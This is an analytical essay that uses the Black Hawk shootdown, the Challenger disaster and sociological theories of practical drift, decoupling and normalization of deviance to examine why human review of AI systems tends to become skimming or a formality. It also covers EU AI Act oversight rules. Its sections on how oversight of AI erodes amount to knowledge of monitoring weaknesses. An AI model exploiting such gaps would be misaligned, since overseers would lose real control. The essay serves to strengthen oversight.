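The AWACS also carried an officer, known as the Airborne Command Element, who served as the "eyes and ears" of the operation's air director. He could order fighters to break off an attack. The written orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, which would give commanders time to check, but the F-15 pilots did not call him.

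He heard them anyway, over the radio. He told the accident board that he suspected an Iraqi trap and was trying to form a plan. He didn't step in because he thought the pilots hadn't yet committed to an attack, and he didn't expect them to act so fast. He was on the loop, but the pilots shot down the helicopters before he had decided whether to intervene.

The board reported that the airborne commander had no decision-making authority, relying on testimony from a general who had left his post a few days before the shootdown. GAO found this wrong because the written orders and the air director both gave the commander the power to stop an engagement. But GAO thought it hard to say whether a direct call from the pilots would have saved the helicopters. The commander knew about the interception without the call, but didn't know that the helicopters were friendly.

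### Snook's four states

Snook uses two distinctions to explain how an organisation gets into this position. The first is between tightly coupled units, which depend heavily on what the others do, and loosely coupled units, which can get on with their own work. The second is between rule-based action, in which people follow the procedure, and task-based action, in which they do what seems necessary for the job in front of them. Together these distinctions give four possible states.

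| State | Coupling | What guides action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners write procedures for the worst case |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | People follow the procedures on ordinary days, when much of the effort seems wasted |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Each unit settles into its own shortcuts |
| Failed | Tight | The task | The units suddenly depend on one another, and their shortcuts clash |

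*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes the cycle in which these states follow one another. Planners imagine the worst day and, because nobody wants to be blamed for lax rules, require too much rather than too little. Staff then find that the worst day hardly ever comes and that the full procedure gets in the way of their work, so they begin to skip steps and the engineered state breaks down. The applied state is more stable because the shortcuts suit the work and each day without an accident makes them more of a habit.

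Then something unusual happens and the units need one another again. The safeguards were designed on the assumption that everyone would follow the written procedure, but by now nobody does. Each unit knows about its own shortcuts but assumes that the other units still follow the procedure, and Bisbey considers this mistaken assumption the immediate cause of disaster.

Each shortcut can look reasonable, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose three teams independently check for the same dangerous mistake, and each misses it one time in ten. All three then miss it one time in 1,000. If one team switches to a quicker method that misses half of the mistakes while the other two stay careful, the chance of a mistake getting past everyone rises to only one in 200, which may be acceptable given the time saved. But if all three teams reason this way and switch, the chance rises to one in eight.

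The AWACS crew's handling of helicopters fits this pattern. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone, and a second was supposed to take over when they entered it. Crews had stopped making this handover for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think they stopped because helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone for a short time, so handing them over and back seemed inefficient. On 14 April the helicopters went much deeper. The first controller was still responsible for them and thought they were near the border, while the second, who was responsible for the F-15s, didn't know they were in the zone.

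No accident had shown that the shortcut was dangerous. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff noted afterwards that the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident. Most of those hours did not test the arrangement that failed, so they were weak evidence that it was safe. Suppose helicopters had been deep in the zone during a fighter search only ten times before. Even if each occasion had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been a 35% chance of all ten passing without one.

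### Rasmussen's boundary

Three years before *Friendly Fire*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a similar idea in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if work crosses the first, the workload is more than staff can bear if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do things, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures tend to move it towards the third. Safety campaigns push back, but people seldom know exactly where the third boundary is until they have crossed it.

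His example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different places had made separate decisions about the ship's cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, each trying to save time or money. None of them could easily see which other defences were already weak, because that depended on decisions in other departments.

Rasmussen gives more weight than Snook to cost pressure from competitors, which a defender of the incentive claim would welcome. But he also concludes that rules in any workplace are in practice "never followed to the letter", because the people who write instructions can't foresee every local circumstance. Nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and civil servants can disrupt their own offices by following every rule.

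This makes the theory harder to test. If people break rules everywhere, an investigator will find broken rules before any accident, whether or not they caused it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks that people who vary their methods are usually drifting towards success as they learn to cope with uncertainty. *Rasmussen and practical drift* includes both objections, though it is otherwise sympathetic to the theory. The F-16 squadron leader illustrates Hollnagel's point. He departed from the normal arrangements by obtaining the helicopter schedules, which made his pilots safer.

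A proper test would compare organisations that drifted and had accidents with others that drifted just as far and didn't. Bisbey found no direct empirical research on practical drift as of 2014, only reconstructions of disasters. The simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduce the movement towards danger that Rasmussen described, which shows that his mechanism is coherent. But they start from his assumptions, so they can't show how common the mechanism is.

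### Drift or indiscipline?

Officers who had run the operation gave GAO a different explanation, that the F-15 pilots were undisciplined. About a week before the shootdown, an airborne commander had told two F-15 pilots to "knock off" the interception of an Iraqi aircraft because he had worked out that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. The pilots didn't respond to several calls and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening several F-15 pilots, including those two, came to ask him whether he was a "combat player".

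The air director supported the airborne commander and, at the next meeting of unit commanders, told the F-15 representative that the airborne commander's word was final and that the written orders must be followed. GAO could not establish whether the wingman in the shootdown, who was also the squadron's commander, attended that meeting. But officials said the whole fighter community knew about the incident and the instruction. The accident board had never heard of the instruction.

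In late February or early March, the operation had also held a safety meeting about flight discipline after near-collisions in the air, unsafe refuelling and unsafe take-offs. The task force's commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff and help supervise the other pilots, but a superior had told him none could be spared.

The F-15 pilots may also have been in a hurry. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only shootdown and all of those in Bosnia, and the rivalry between the two groups had become intense. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force's commander thought this partly explained the F-15 pilots' haste, since calling the airborne commander would have delayed them and spoiled their chance of a shootdown. They had no military need to rush. The officer directing the mission from the ground said they could have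 flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel.

This doesn't fit well with drift as Snook describes it, a slow change that people hardly notice. A senior officer had restated the rule a week earlier, and the pilots it applied to had openly resented it. But a legal adviser to the accident board told GAO that calling the airborne commander "may not have been common practice" at the time. If so, the two pilots acted much as their colleagues did, and one spoken instruction had not yet changed the habit.

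The witnesses had interests of their own. The Air Force had investigated the task force's commander, the air director and the mission director over the same accident, and describing the pilots as reckless made all three look better. The pilots also had reason to slant their accounts. Leveson and colleagues point out that the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide and that their explanations changed considerably within a week or so. The most credible witness may be the operations officer of the pilots' squadron, who had little to gain by criticising them. He told GAO that they had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions.

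Indiscipline probably explains the missing call better than drift does. It explains the AWACS crew's conduct much less well, since nobody has suggested that the controllers wanted a helicopter shot down or defied an order to hand the Black Hawks over. The remedies also differ, because commanders can supervise and punish defiant pilots, but punishment does little to stop a shortcut that nobody thinks of as breaking a rule.

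### Ladkin and Leveson against Snook

Snook's account has harsh critics among safety engineers, including Peter Ladkin. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless". He also complains that Snook made central use of the idea of migration to the boundary without crediting Rasmussen for it, and says that Leveson shared his opinion of Snook's analysis.

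In *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004) analyse the causes of the shootdown, starting from the executive summary of the accident board's report, and compare their results with Snook's. They use Why-Because Analysis, which involves working backwards from an accident and checking, for each factor, whether the next event would still have happened without it.

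The complaint about credit concerns Snook's scholarship and doesn't affect whether drift happens. Rasmussen reached a similar theory from industrial accidents, which if anything supports Snook's. The complaint about causes is more serious because Snook built his theory from this one accident, and if he misjudged what caused it, he loses his main evidence.

Leveson and colleagues dispute one of those causes, Snook's explanation that the handover did not happen because a broken computer terminal interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that crews normally kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two controllers sat side by side in their usual seats, so a working terminal would not have guaranteed a handover. Their account makes the accident look more like drift than Snook's does.

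Their main disagreement is about where to look for causes. In their model, accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce its safety requirements. They go through each level of command, from the pilots up towards the Joint Chiefs, asking what that level should have prevented and why it didn't. Drift is only one of the answers. Others are incompatible radios, poor training in recognising helicopters, and separate Army and Air Force chains of command that met only at the top. The AWACS crew had never worked together before that day and had done one of the two required simulator sessions. That session used out-of-date maps and didn't list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

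In some cases there was no rule to drift from. The operation had no written procedure for how an AWACS crew should handle helicopters inside the zone, so crews adapted their practice for other aircraft. Other rules existed but were poorly taught. The Air Force Secretary wrote in 1993 that crews on such missions needed no special training because "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient", a judgement that Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, calls fatally inaccurate. Leveson and colleagues report that these briefings simplified the rules on opening fire. Some pilots didn't know, for example, that they had to consider whether an unidentified aircraft might be in distress.

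They accept that crews had moved towards quicker methods over the years, but find that nobody had the job of noticing. The operation had no formal system for comparing what crews did with what the rules required, so the task force's commander relied on his own impressions as a passenger and an F-16 pilot. The operation did put experienced staff on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how the work was done in practice. On 14 April, one of these staff was taking a break in the galley and another was asleep.

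This seems a better guide to prevention than Snook's account, because a commander can't stop people from adapting but can find out how they have adapted. It is less useful for judging which failures mattered most. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and anyone who looks for failures at every level of a large organisation will find plenty.

### Punishments and repairs

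The Air Force investigated 14 officers. It court-martialled one, the captain who supervised the AWACS controllers, and the court acquitted him. Another received a formal punishment that amounted to a letter of reprimand. Nine more got letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The Air Force had charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but dropped the charges. In August 1995, soon after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and disqualified three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

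The armed forces also made hundreds of corrections, some within a day. They put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. Before entering the zone, every aircraft now had to confirm by voice that its Mode IV transponder worked. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews, and the task force finally got its F-15 pilot.

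If the theory of drift is right, some of these repairs will last longer than others. Bisbey warns that organisations tend to respond to a disaster by adding procedures, which widens the gap between the rules and the daily work and starts the cycle again. The voice check is vulnerable to drift because a tired crew may well skip it after a thousand successful checks, whereas painted stripes require no repeated effort from the crew. In October 1995 a second assessment team visited the operation and added 166 recommendations to the more than 40 from the first. Most new procedures can't have helped much if crews had no time to follow them.

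### What carries over to AI

The F-15s' equipment failed to show that the helicopters were friendly, but two people, not a machine, decided that they were hostile and chose to fire. The accident also isn't an example of automation bias. If the brief Mode IV reply was real, the lead pilot trusted his equipment too little.

The case is more relevant to the people who supervise AI. Suppose an engineer at a company approves each change that an AI makes to a live system, a second team watches for trouble, and a manager can halt everything. The engineer may start to skim, trusting the second team to catch problems, and that team may relax because it assumes the engineer has read every change. Snook's mechanism requires only people, rules and long quiet periods, so it could operate here as it did on the AWACS. The AI would then be deciding which changes go live, much as two pilots came to decide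 whether to fire once they stopped calling the airborne commander.

The shootdown can't show how often practice drifts from rules or how quickly. Drift might be slower in a company whose software records how long each approval took, since a manager could see the reviews getting shorter. The task force's commander had no such record. But the speed of many AI systems is a reason to expect worse, because they would leave a supervisor less time to intervene than the airborne commander had. He was already listening, had the authority to intervene and suspected that something was wrong, and the two pilots still acted before he did.

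## The case that rules can stay on paper while practice goes another way

Practical drift starts from a rule people once followed. But an organisation can also adopt a rule that never governs its daily work, and keep it for years because having the rule is useful in itself. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why a sensible organisation might do this.

### Rules as a source of legitimacy

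Meyer and Rowan, two Stanford sociologists, argue that organisations often adopt departments, procedures and job descriptions because courts, governments, professions and the public expect them. An organisation with the expected structures looks responsible and finds it easier to get money and survive, whether or not the structures improve its work. Most theorists at the time assumed that organisations have these structures because they coordinate work efficiently.

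General rules often fit particular jobs badly. Enforcing every rule would slow the work down, but an organisation that openly dropped the rules would lose its good standing. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means that they keep their formal rules while staff do the work in whatever way is practical and managers avoid looking closely. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, because a real inspection might reveal the gap between the rules and the practice.

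Practice can depart from the rules without anyone lying. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders often prefer not to check either. Meyer and Rowan think this good faith is genuine and may even be the best way to get people to work hard under rules that don't fit.

They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and find it faulty, so a carmaker can't stay in business on good paperwork alone. It is much harder to show that a school taught a pupil badly. Human review of AI is more like teaching in this respect. A regulator can easily confirm that a hospital employs reviewers, but that doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they would notice.

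Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it. Later researchers have documented gaps between rules and practice. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large American companies that adopted plans to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that companies were keeping their managers under control. Some carried out the plans, while others left them largely symbolic. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures let practice depart from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned. A fine might well deter a manager who is faking compliance,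 but it would probably do less for a company whose offices have each improvised something different without head office noticing.

Decoupling also complicates the case for liability. Meyer and Rowan note that using accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". If courts applying a negligence rule accept having a human reviewer as reasonable care, a company can protect itself by hiring one, and has much less reason to find out whether the reviewer catches anything. More liability would then lead companies to hire more reviewers without necessarily improving the reviews. A defender of the incentive claim can fairly reply that such a company's incentives aren't sound, because it doesn't bear the full cost of its errors. Strict liability would remove this protection, because the company would pay for an error whether or not it had a reviewer.

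### A review that officials skip, and one that catches nothing

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of gap. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule and doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide 1,000 claims a day and requires an official to review every decision. The AI gets 20 claims wrong each day. With policy–practice decoupling, the officials approve claims in batches without opening the files, and all 20 errors go through. With means–ends decoupling, they open every file, read the AI's reasons and sign. But the reasons are plausible and the officials have only a few minutes for each case, so they catch just two of the 20 errors.

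An auditor could discover the batch approvals from the agency's computer logs, which would show that nobody had opened the files. If the officials did open them, the same logs would make the agency look exemplary, even if the reviews hardly worked. To discover the failure, someone would need to know the right answers, for example by planting known errors in the files and counting how many the officials catch.

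Bromley and Powell think that demands for accountability increasingly press organisations to align their practices with their policies, and that means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more serious problem. They expect organisations with this problem to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. After an embarrassing mistake, the benefits agency might add a checklist, a second signature and a committee to monitor the checklist. These would take time that officials could have spent on difficult claims.

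### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a safety standard can weaken while everyone involved believes they are complying with it. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because they feared the seals could fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. Managers overruled them, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

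Vaughan first took this for ordinary misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official commission's report made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had been reckless. Such managers would fit Kagan and Scholz's model of the amoral calculator. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan observes that this model attributes misconduct to the calculations of individual decision-makers.

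She changed her mind after reading NASA's documents. She examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For example, the commission had understood NASA's waivers to mean that managers were casually waiving safety requirements, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure.

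Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, her term for how a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because nothing has gone wrong. Engineers had seen the O-rings eroding on earlier flights and documented it openly. But the shuttle came back each time, so NASA treated the erosion as acceptable, and each acceptance made the next one easier. Barkett and colleagues add that pressure from a much-delayed launch schedule had reversed the burden of proof. NASA had once required people to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe, which is hard to do under untried conditions.

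NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam struck it. A few days later the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan says that someone in his job might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986. Everyone at NASA knew by 2003 how serious the loss of a shuttle was, and the agency still got used to another warning sign. This is some evidence that fear of a disaster doesn't prevent normalization, even in an organisation that has already had one.

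In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book on Challenger, Allinson objects that Vaughan makes the launch decision look routine and the disaster inevitable. The objection is fair for the evening before the launch, because the engineers had warned of the danger and the managers could have waited for warmer weather. NASA's habits may explain why the managers found the warning unconvincing, but they don't show that the managers had to launch. Vaughan's evidence may also be biased towards her conclusion, since people who write documents for official reviews usually try to make their decisions look proper.

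Still, Vaughan had gone looking for wrongdoing, which makes her change of mind more credible. In *Theorizing disaster*, she describes how working through her own mistakes led her to mistakes in the documentary record. The commission may have understood the engineering less well than she did. She told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that the commission heard from too few working engineers and mostly ignored Leon Ray, the person at NASA most closely connected with the booster joints.

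### Telling the explanations apart

Normalization of deviance and practical drift both happen gradually while nothing goes wrong. But the AWACS crews departed from the arrangement for handing over aircraft without anyone revising it, whereas NASA changed its official standard through analyses, meetings and signatures, so the practice still matched the paperwork. In normalization, unlike in policy–practice decoupling, the people involved believe they are complying.

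The benefits agency could lose its human review in any of these ways.

| Explanation | What happens to the review | What staff believe | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | Officials sign without opening the files | The officials know they are skipping it, and others trust them to do it | Logs of which files officials opened |
| Means–ends decoupling | Officials read every file but miss most errors | They are following the rule and it works | Planted errors |
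| Practical drift | Each team shortens its own part of the check | The other teams still do theirs in full | Comparing each team's work with the written procedure |
| Normalization of deviance | Managers formally exempt more and more kinds of claim, because earlier exemptions did no visible harm | They are following the rules and each exemption is justified | Comparing today's rules with the original ones, and asking what evidence supported each change |

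A routine audit compares what people do with what the current rules require, so it would miss normalization of deviance. The agency would get a clean report while exempt claims went out unread.

### Human oversight of government algorithms

Governments often allow an algorithm to influence sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

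Restrictions on solely automated decisions give agencies a reason to add a person to the process for show. The best-known restriction, in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". On a literal reading, an agency could avoid it by having an official approve every result without thinking.

Green worries more that officials who take oversight seriously are often bad at it. Police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, which inflates detention rates. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

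Some regulators try to detect reviews that are only a formality by checking how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. Official guidance in Europe and Britain warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. Utah treats agreement as a good sign in one of its prescription pilots. But high agreement may mean that the AI is nearly always right or that the reviewers have stopped reading, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Setting a target for disagreement wouldn't help, because the studies Green cites mostly find that people override algorithms in the wrong cases.

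A human reviewer can also take the blame for other people's decisions. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that produced the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the operators, because they chose to put the system into use. If Green is right, requiring human review can make incentives worse by protecting the people who decide whether to delegate.

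Green would require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, along with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Much of the research also concerns risk scores and facial recognition from before 2022, whereas today's chatbots can answer a reviewer's questions. That might make their mistakes easier to find or more persuasive. Either way, Green's demand for evidence seems right, because an agency can't know in advance whether its reviewers will resemble the staff in Allegheny County or the police in London.

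### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act at least recognises the problem. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

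Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, and it sets no minimum. A provider could supply a stop button, a good manual and a warning about automation bias, and the overseers might still approve nearly everything. Much depends on how courts and regulators interpret "effectively".

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. But this rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if European or national law treats it as disproportionate. The police may therefore be exempt, even though the London study found that officers trusted this technology far too much.

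Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The rules will cover systems in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company selling to private customers therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

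One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The law presumes that a system meeting the standards complies with the corresponding requirements. Unless the remaining standards require evidence that overseers catch mistakes, a provider may be able to prove compliance without such evidence.

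### Normalization in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues believe that the companies developing AI are prone to the normalization of deviance. They compare the Challenger disaster with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms behind these accidents.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case. Past success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The ordinary division of work can also keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, even when no one is trying to hide anything, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators habitually handled minor faults informally and didn't report them. Finally, independent oversight erodes as regulators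 become less adversarial towards the companies they regulate and work with them more closely.

Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI development. Competition creates the pressure, and each model a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Safety staff work apart from the product teams and have different incentives, and testers may document a problem but lack the authority to delay a release. The companies also write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Several safety researchers have resigned publicly, complaining that their employers put products before safety. Their accounts are valuable because they saw the decisions from inside, but people who resign in protest are probably not typical of safety staff.

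Barkett and colleagues admit that the comparison with past disasters can't establish that AI companies are normalizing deviance now. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review suggests that normalization is widespread, but it doesn't show how often it ends badly.

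A company that loosens its safety policy may have grown used to a danger, or it may have learned that the old policy was stricter than necessary. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by studying many policy revisions over time. They expect revisions to follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitors' actions if companies are normalizing deviance. This is a sensible test, but its results could be hard to interpret. A rival's new model adds competitive pressure, and its behavior in use also provides new evidence about safety, so both explanations may predict a revision at the same time.

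AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA did. They employ large safety teams, and some publicise the risks. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify. They also think new rules and accountability measures are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because normalization happens while people are following rules. That would count against the strong version of the incentive claim, although production pressure is itself an incentive.

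### Can a paper rule become real?

A rule that exists only on paper may still be worth having, because it gives people something to enforce later. Employees can cite it to their managers, auditors can check compliance with it, and victims can sue over it. Sociologists use the term "recoupling" for practice coming to match a formal rule again.

Staff can sometimes make a rule on paper work in practice. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who commit themselves to an organisation's public image also commit to making things work behind the scenes. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were supposed to use their own judgement, and they did correct many of the algorithm's errors. A reviewer hired mainly for appearances may also take the job seriously.

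Regulators have already strengthened the GDPR's weak rule through their interpretation of it. Green reports that European data protection authorities said in guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that Britain's regulator warned that the rule still covers decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. Regulators could not have done this if legislators had left the rule out because it was easy to evade. However, the guidance isn't evidence that officials now review decisions more carefully.

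The EU's 2026 regulation gives inspectors more powers. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system and order the company to keep its records. A company that refuses an ordered inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day. Inspectors with these powers should be able to discover when a review never took place.

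Lawsuits have a less encouraging record. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, so long as they used their own discretion and the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. The court required a written warning but no evidence that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

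Audits and lawsuits are better at exposing a skipped review than a useless one, because a skipped review leaves evidence in the logs. If Bromley and Powell are right, this kind of enforcement may replace skipped reviews with useless ones. If auditors forced the benefits agency's officials to stop approving claims in batches and open every file, the agency would be following its own rule, but the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants would fall only from 20 a day to 18.

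## Whether drift is only bad incentives at a lower level

A defender of the incentive claim can accept this account of the shortcuts in northern Iraq and still deny that drift is a cause separate from bad incentives. Shortcuts save somebody time or trouble. The AWACS crews who stopped handing over helicopters had less to do, and the F-15 pilots who skipped the call to the airborne commander had a better chance of a shootdown. On this view, people let practice drift because doing so lightens their workload, helps them meet deadlines or improves their chances of promotion, and an organisation that fixed those incentives would stop the drift.

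The inequality for when a firm should delegate also applies to a single engineer. Suppose an engineer has to read every change that an AI makes to a live system, which takes two hours a day. A disaster would cost the company $2 billion, but the engineer would lose at most their job. The engineer may therefore gain by skimming, even if they know the true odds of a disaster.

The psychologist James Reason gives this argument some support. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, he describes rule-breaking in an environment that "rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance". His example is a city park, where walkers wear muddy tracks across the grass because the planned paths aren't the shortest way to the station.

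If drift is like this, making the company pay for disasters won't change what the engineer does unless the company passes the incentive on to the engineer, which is hard to do.

### Rewarding what can be measured

The obvious way to pass it on is to pay people for good work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire when only part of the work is measurable. They start with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

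In the model, a worker divides attention between two equally tiring tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker is content to do a certain amount, say eight hours a day, for a flat wage, and will divide the hours however the employer asks. If the employer then offers a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra money, so the worker abandons the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind is a flat wage with no bonus.

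The number of changes an engineer approves is easier to measure than the care taken in reviewing them. A company that promotes engineers for clearing the queue gives them an incentive to approve changes without reading them.

A small bonus can still make sense if the two tasks compete less directly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and still does some of both tasks, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

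a = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and k is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of approving changes is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of careful reading. If reading is worth $120 an hour, the best bonus is $40. If it is worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero, and above that the company should penalise speed.

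Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that don't involve pay. An employer can restrict the competing activity, or split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. A software company could have one team deliver changes and another review them, with the reviewers on flat pay and without delivery targets.

The multitask model probably explains much of what looks like drift, and a defender of the incentive claim can fairly use it. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on liability alone. A company might bear the full loss from a disaster and still be unable to give its reviewers sound incentives, because it can't observe the care it wants to reward.

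### What a clean record proves

Better rewards also wouldn't help people who already want safety and wrongly believe they have it, like the general in Iraq who was reassured by his own uneventful helicopter flights. Disasters are rare even in dangerous systems, so people are slow to learn of the danger from experience.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of five years without a disaster is 0.99⁵, or 95%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a system ten times as dangerous will still probably get through five years without one. A manager who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after five years without a disaster, still give the higher rate a 38% chance.

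Showing that the rate is below 1% takes far longer. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a system with a rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing so good a record. The organisation needs about 299 clean system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year), because 0.99ⁿ first drops below 5% when n is 299. A 95% probability that the rate is below 1% is a different claim, which would also depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that people use both kinds of "confidence" to make decisions, although the two mean very different things.

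*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and a type of self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A large fleet can drive that far, but a company with a single AI running its live systems would need three centuries to collect 299 system-years.

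Other evidence can shorten the wait. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would give a 95% probability of meeting the target if the assessor was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target requires. But the assessor needs good grounds for that confidence, and even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety argument under which the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the doubt.

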